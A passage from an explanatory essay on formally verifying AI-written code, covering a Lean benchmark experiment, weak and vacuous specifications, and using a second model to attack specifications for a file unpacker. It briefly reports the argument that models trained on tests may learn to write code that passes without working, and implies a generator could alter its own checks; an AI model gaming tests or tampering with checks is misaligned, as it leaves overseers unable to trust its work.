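Any code the theorem doesn't cover can undo the proof's benefit, as the archive parser did. For the unpacker, that code might be a script that calls the program with the wrong folder, or a second program that replaces a folder with a symbolic link between the check and the write.

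A proof about source code depends on the compiler and the runtime. Proving properties of the finished machine code can reduce that dependence. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes such a proof for a Linux program on x86 processors, which most office computers use. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that a team at Google DeepMind did the same for the messaging app Signal's encryption library, compiled for Arm processors. If a compiler inserted a hidden change, as in Thompson's trick with the C compiler, such a proof would fail if the change violated the property being proved. Other proofs are about a simplified model of the program. FlashProve, a system that produces cryptographic proof of which language model wrote a reply, exists as a paper, a formal protocol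 in Lean and running code. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that its developers don't promise that the three match.

The proof assumes that the processor, memory and disk work as specified. A fault in a memory chip can change a folder name after the program has checked it. No proof about the program can remove this risk, though it is small for an unpacker used in an office.

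### Should proofs replace tests?

Amrollahi and colleagues argue for proofs in coding benchmarks. Their basic argument, essentially Dijkstra's, is that no finite set of tests, however good, can separate correct code from merely plausible code. They add that models trained to pass tests may learn to write code that passes but doesn't necessarily work.

In their experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 wrote programs for two benchmarks of small Lean tasks, Verina and VeriBench. When a program passed its tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove it correct and, if those failed, another 50 to prove it wrong.

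| Outcome | Opus 4.6, Verina | Opus 4.6, VeriBench | GPT-5.1, Verina | GPT-5.1, VeriBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed tests, proved correct | 29 | 1 | 35 | 1 |
| Passed tests, proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed tests, neither proved | 113 | 59 | 101 | 43 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 61 | 8 | 52 |
| Dropped out earlier | 37 | 32 | 45 | 57 |

Of the 382 programs that passed their tests, the models proved 66 correct and none wrong, leaving 316 undecided. This is better evidence of the models' ability to write proofs than of the quality of the tests, since no program that passed was shown to be faulty. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the 316 are probably correct, but argue that a user still has no machine-checked reason to trust them. That is true, though current models should leave far fewer programs unproved. Claude has since proved properties of real libraries, with proofs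 far longer than any these tasks need.

Their evidence that tests miss real bugs comes from six faults in popular Python libraries, selected from about 20 attempts. In each case, the library's own tests accepted the faulty code, while a short specification (median 28 lines) distinguished it from the repaired version. But they wrote the specifications from the bug reports, so the results show that a specification can express these bugs but leave open whether anyone would have thought of the right condition before the bug appeared.

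Zac Hatfield-Dodds, one of the researchers behind the property-testing agent that found the NumPy bug, argues that formal verification is overrated as a route to AI safety. The best reason to agree is that the important claims about AI safety are hard to write as theorems. The claim that the unpacker writes only inside a given folder involves just a program and a disk, but whether an AI system will help anyone do serious harm depends on people, what they already know and what they do next. Nobody has a mathematical model of those that deserves much trust.

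Experience with ordinary software also supports some caution. According to Inc. Russia, Will Wilson, who runs the testing company Antithesis, says the company spent millions of dollars on formal verification and then found more flaws in the verified code through its own tests. In the same article, June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who founded the verification company Proofcraft, warn that specifications written by AI can give developers a false sense of security. Metz writes in *Cyber Defence* that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using a program.

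Some of these people have money at stake. Wilson sells testing, and Clark Barrett, who wrote the benchmark paper with Amrollahi, is co-chief executive of &Truth, a start-up that sells verification. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Amrollahi and colleagues don't claim that all software can be verified today or that developers should abandon tests, and their examples are functions with an exact right answer. For the folder rule, a proof is clearly better than any number of failed attacks, but most large programs also have many requirements that nobody can state exactly, and a proof doesn't help with those.

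### Attacking the specification

Both sides agree that a proof is only as good as its specification. One of the six Python bugs shows how easily a specification can be too weak. A *derangement* of a list is a rearrangement in which nothing stays in its original place. The mathematics library SymPy had a filter meant to accept only derangements, but it compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the original. Given the list [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0], in which nothing has moved. The specification requires that whenever the filter accepts a candidate, every position has changed. That requirement excludes the bug, but a filter that rejects everything would also satisfy it. Amrollahi and colleagues made the specification this weak on purpose, because they only wanted to separate the faulty code from the repair, but it would be useless as a rule for accepting new software.

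A *vacuous* specification is worse, because every program satisfies it. Suppose the statement about the unpacker begins "for every valid archive", and the generator defines "valid". If its definition contradicts itself, for example by requiring a file count that is both positive and zero, no archive is valid. The theorem is then true of any unpacker, including one that erases the disk, and the kernel accepts the proof because its logic is correct. In a less obvious version, the definition excludes archives with symbolic links, which are the dangerous ones, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

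Reading the specification carefully helps, but looking for a bad program that satisfies it works better, because people who read a plausible sentence tend to think of the programs it was meant to describe. VeriScale attacks specifications this way, using wrong implementations. The operator can do the same by asking the attacker for unpackers that obey every written rule but are still unacceptable.

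Suppose the draft has three rules:

- **A.** The unpacker writes only inside the chosen folder.
- **B.** If it reports success, the folder contains exactly the files that the archive format prescribes.
- **C.** It reports success on every well-formed archive within the stated limits.

| Wrong unpacker | Rule A alone | A and B | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes nothing and reports success | accepts it | rejects it | rejects it |
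| Refuses every archive | accepts it | accepts it | rejects it |
| Works correctly but sends a copy of every file to a stranger | accepts it | accepts it | accepts it |

The last program shows that the specification needs a fourth rule, covering network connections. The attacker might then propose an unpacker that takes a year to finish, and the operator would add a time limit.

An attacker can also attack the definitions. Most file systems allow *hard links*, which give one file two names. Suppose the chosen folder already contains a file called `notes.txt`, which is also `accounts.txt` in somebody else's folder. If the unpacker overwrites `notes.txt`, it changes `accounts.txt` too. By the definition above, the file lies inside the folder, because you can reach it without following a symbolic link. The theorem is true and the kernel accepts the proof, but the program has still changed a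 file outside the folder. A better rule would require every file with a name outside the folder to stay unchanged.

Breaks like this take little work to confirm. The attacker only has to supply one starting state, one archive and one bad result that the specification permits, without proving anything about a whole program. A script can evaluate the rules on that example. A person then has to agree that the result is bad, which is usually easy with a concrete example.

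The operator should also test for the opposite mistake, rules that no sound unpacker can satisfy because they contradict each other or demand something the format doesn't allow. Checking the rules against a few thousand ordinary archives and the old program's output will expose most such errors. The same run shows how many of the staff's archives count as "valid". If none do, the specification is vacuous, and if only 60% do, somebody should examine the other 40%.

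When the attacker can't find another wrong program that meets the specification, the specification is unbroken, which means only that this attacker found no gap in it. All the wrong programs come from one model, which may miss some kinds of error, so the operator should use a different model from the one that drafted the rules. The operator can measure the attacker's catch rate by deleting a rule and checking whether the attacker detects the gap.

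### Dividing the work

The table divides the unpacker's main requirements between proof and attack.

| Requirement | What to prove | What to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Stay inside the folder | The function that writes files, and that nothing else writes | Links, other programs that use the folder, the script that calls the unpacker |
| No crashes or memory errors | The parser, if possible as machine code | Running out of memory, very large archives, the runtime |
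| Stop at 20 gigabytes | That the program counts every byte before writing it | Archives within archives, several copies running at once |
| Produce the right files | Checksums and decompression | Everything else, by comparison with the old program |
| Clear error messages | Nothing | All of it, with a model or a person as judge |

Time and money are becoming weaker reasons to leave something unproved. Anthropic notes that verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Inc. Russia describes a tool by Chuyue Sun and colleagues that verified Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, after three specialists had needed five months for a similar job. But a person still has to check what the theorem means. In the DeepMind project, the agents referred 1% of the codebase to people, which is about 65,000 lines if the codebase means the roughly 6.5 million lines of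 Lean.

A sensible order of work would be:

1. **Attack the specification before the generator starts.** Every later change to the rules may mean a new proof. The generator can comment on the rules but shouldn't have the last word on them.
2. **Attempt a rough proof early.** The company Category Labs began proving properties of a rule for the Monad blockchain when the rule existed only as a design document. As Category Labs' *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes, the attempt exposed a fault within weeks, before anyone had written the code. Even an informal proof can help, as it did in Anthropic's test on 21 old bugs.
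3. **Ask for a program that is easy to prove.** One function that does all the writing is much easier to verify than 30 places that each write a file. If the generator says this isn't possible, the operator should ask why.
4. **Have the kernel check the final version.** The check should run on a machine the generator can't change, with the operator's copy of the statement. Any change to the code requires a new check.
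5. **Send the attacker to the edges of the proof.** Give one attacker the list of assumptions, such as "no other program changes the folder", and ask it to violate each one. Give another the code without the proofs, as in the Lean-zip experiment, so that it doesn't take anything for granted.
6. **Measure the attacker again without the proved faults.** If ten of the 40 planted faults were path tricks and the attacker caught all ten, its score on the others is 26 out of 30. Its miss rate for the faults that can still occur is then 13%, not 10%.

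A proved program can also help to test an unproved one. FlashProve has two programs for checking its cryptographic proofs, a slow one in Lean that the team has proved sound and a fast one in C++ for daily use. They agreed on every test. The company could ask for a slow, simple unpacker with a proof that it follows the archive format, and test the fast Rust version against it. Unlike the old C program, the proved unpacker wouldn't follow `../` out of the folder, so if the two disagreed, the operator would have good reason to suspect the fast one first.
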